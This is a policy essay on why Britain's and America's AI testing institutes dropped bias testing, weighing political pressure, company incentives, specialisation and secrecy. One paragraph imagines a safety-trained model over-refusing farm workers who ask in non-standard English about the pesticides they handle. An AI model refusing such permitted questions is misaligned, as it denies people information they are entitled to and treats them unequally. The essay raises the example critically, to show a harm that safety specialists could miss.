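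More capable models explain much of this, including why these institutions exist. Burnham's shift in November 2026 followed a warning that companies were using AI to build AI. He also said that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined. But progress in AI is no reason to stop testing for bias. In the 2023 founding paper, the government expected existing harms to increase as AI spread through society, so by its own reasoning the case for that testing was getting stronger.

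The need for measurable tests has a similar problem as an explanation for dropping bias. It fits Lutnick's word "demonstrable" and OpenAI's demand that a risk be measurable, but bias is one of the easier harms to measure, as ProPublica's work on COMPAS showed. Britain's institute dropped bias and kept loss of control, which is far harder to measure. OpenAI's other condition, that the harm be instantaneous or beyond remedy, does exclude most discrimination, but that is a judgment about severity.

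The remaining explanation is politics, and in the United States the evidence for it is direct. When Lutnick announced the change, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". *Wired* had reported in March 2025 that NIST told the institute's research partners to stop referring to AI fairness and to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

The evidence that Britain acted to please Washington is circumstantial. Kyle's party had run the institute for seven months without changing its remit. He renamed it at a security conference 25 days after Trump took office. Less than a week earlier, Vice-President JD Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit where Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final statement. The reference to freedom of speech is also odd, because it was not among the institute's testing priorities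 but was a favourite subject of the new American administration. Kyle said that his department dealt with bias in other programmes. In the UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), he added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. Both explanations could be true, and no British official is known to have said that the government wanted to please Washington.

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote short lists in 2023, under President Biden, so politics can't explain the companies' policies. They may have kept the lists short because a company that promises to hold back a product if it fails a test has an interest in having few tests and a high threshold. This is only an inference from incentives, but it also fits OpenAI's decision to shorten its list in 2025.

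### Should a testing body stick to severe risks?

The British founding paper contains a strong argument for specialising, although it does not use it that way. It says that only governments can test whether a model would help to build a weapon, because the testers need access to very sensitive knowledge. A journalist can't lawfully find out whether a chatbot's advice on nerve agents is correct, for example. But outsiders can do much of the work on bias. With a subscription, the same journalist can send the chatbot a thousand job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count the rejections.

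Staff are the other constraint. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call the institute's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They still want ministers to widen its mandate so that it can help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, partly because pre-release testing is precarious. The institute has no legal power to see a model, so if testing were its only job, it could lose its purpose whenever companies withheld access. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and it did not regain access for 17 days.

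Critics of the renaming were more worried about who would do the work that the institute gave up. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned". Kyle's answer, that bias belonged to programmes such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, only partly addressed this worry. The challenge supports people who develop remedies for bias, but it does not give anyone early access to a frontier model, or the data on how people use one, which the founding paper had said evaluators might need. A journalist with a subscription can find bias only after release, when employers may already be using the model.

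Specialists can also miss the side effects of their own safeguards. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse questions about poisons, and the model starts refusing farm workers who ask in non-standard English about the pesticide they handle. A team that looks only at weapons would consider the safeguard a success, though a colleague who tested for unequal treatment might notice the problem before the farm workers did.

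A security remit brings its own risks. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), Crawford's former colleagues at the AI Now Institute objected to the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory. They argued that frontier models have weaknesses that make using them in defence a national security threat in itself. An institute that helps the military use these models may find it awkward to warn about that threat.

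Secrecy is the better-documented drawback. Under Trump's order, the National Security Agency helps set the threshold for a covered model and decides which models pass it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres check the tests. The government finished its voluntary framework for developers in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had not released it. ProPublica could challenge Northpointe because the scores and arrests were on record, but no journalist could do the same for a classified benchmark, where an error might matter much more.

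There are good arguments for having a team of scientists specialise, but they don't justify a government leaving discrimination to people who have less access and no role when a company hands over its next model. Britain could have kept a separate group for bias, with its own budget and the same right to see models early, for a small part of the £500 million that Burnham's government has since committed to AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services.
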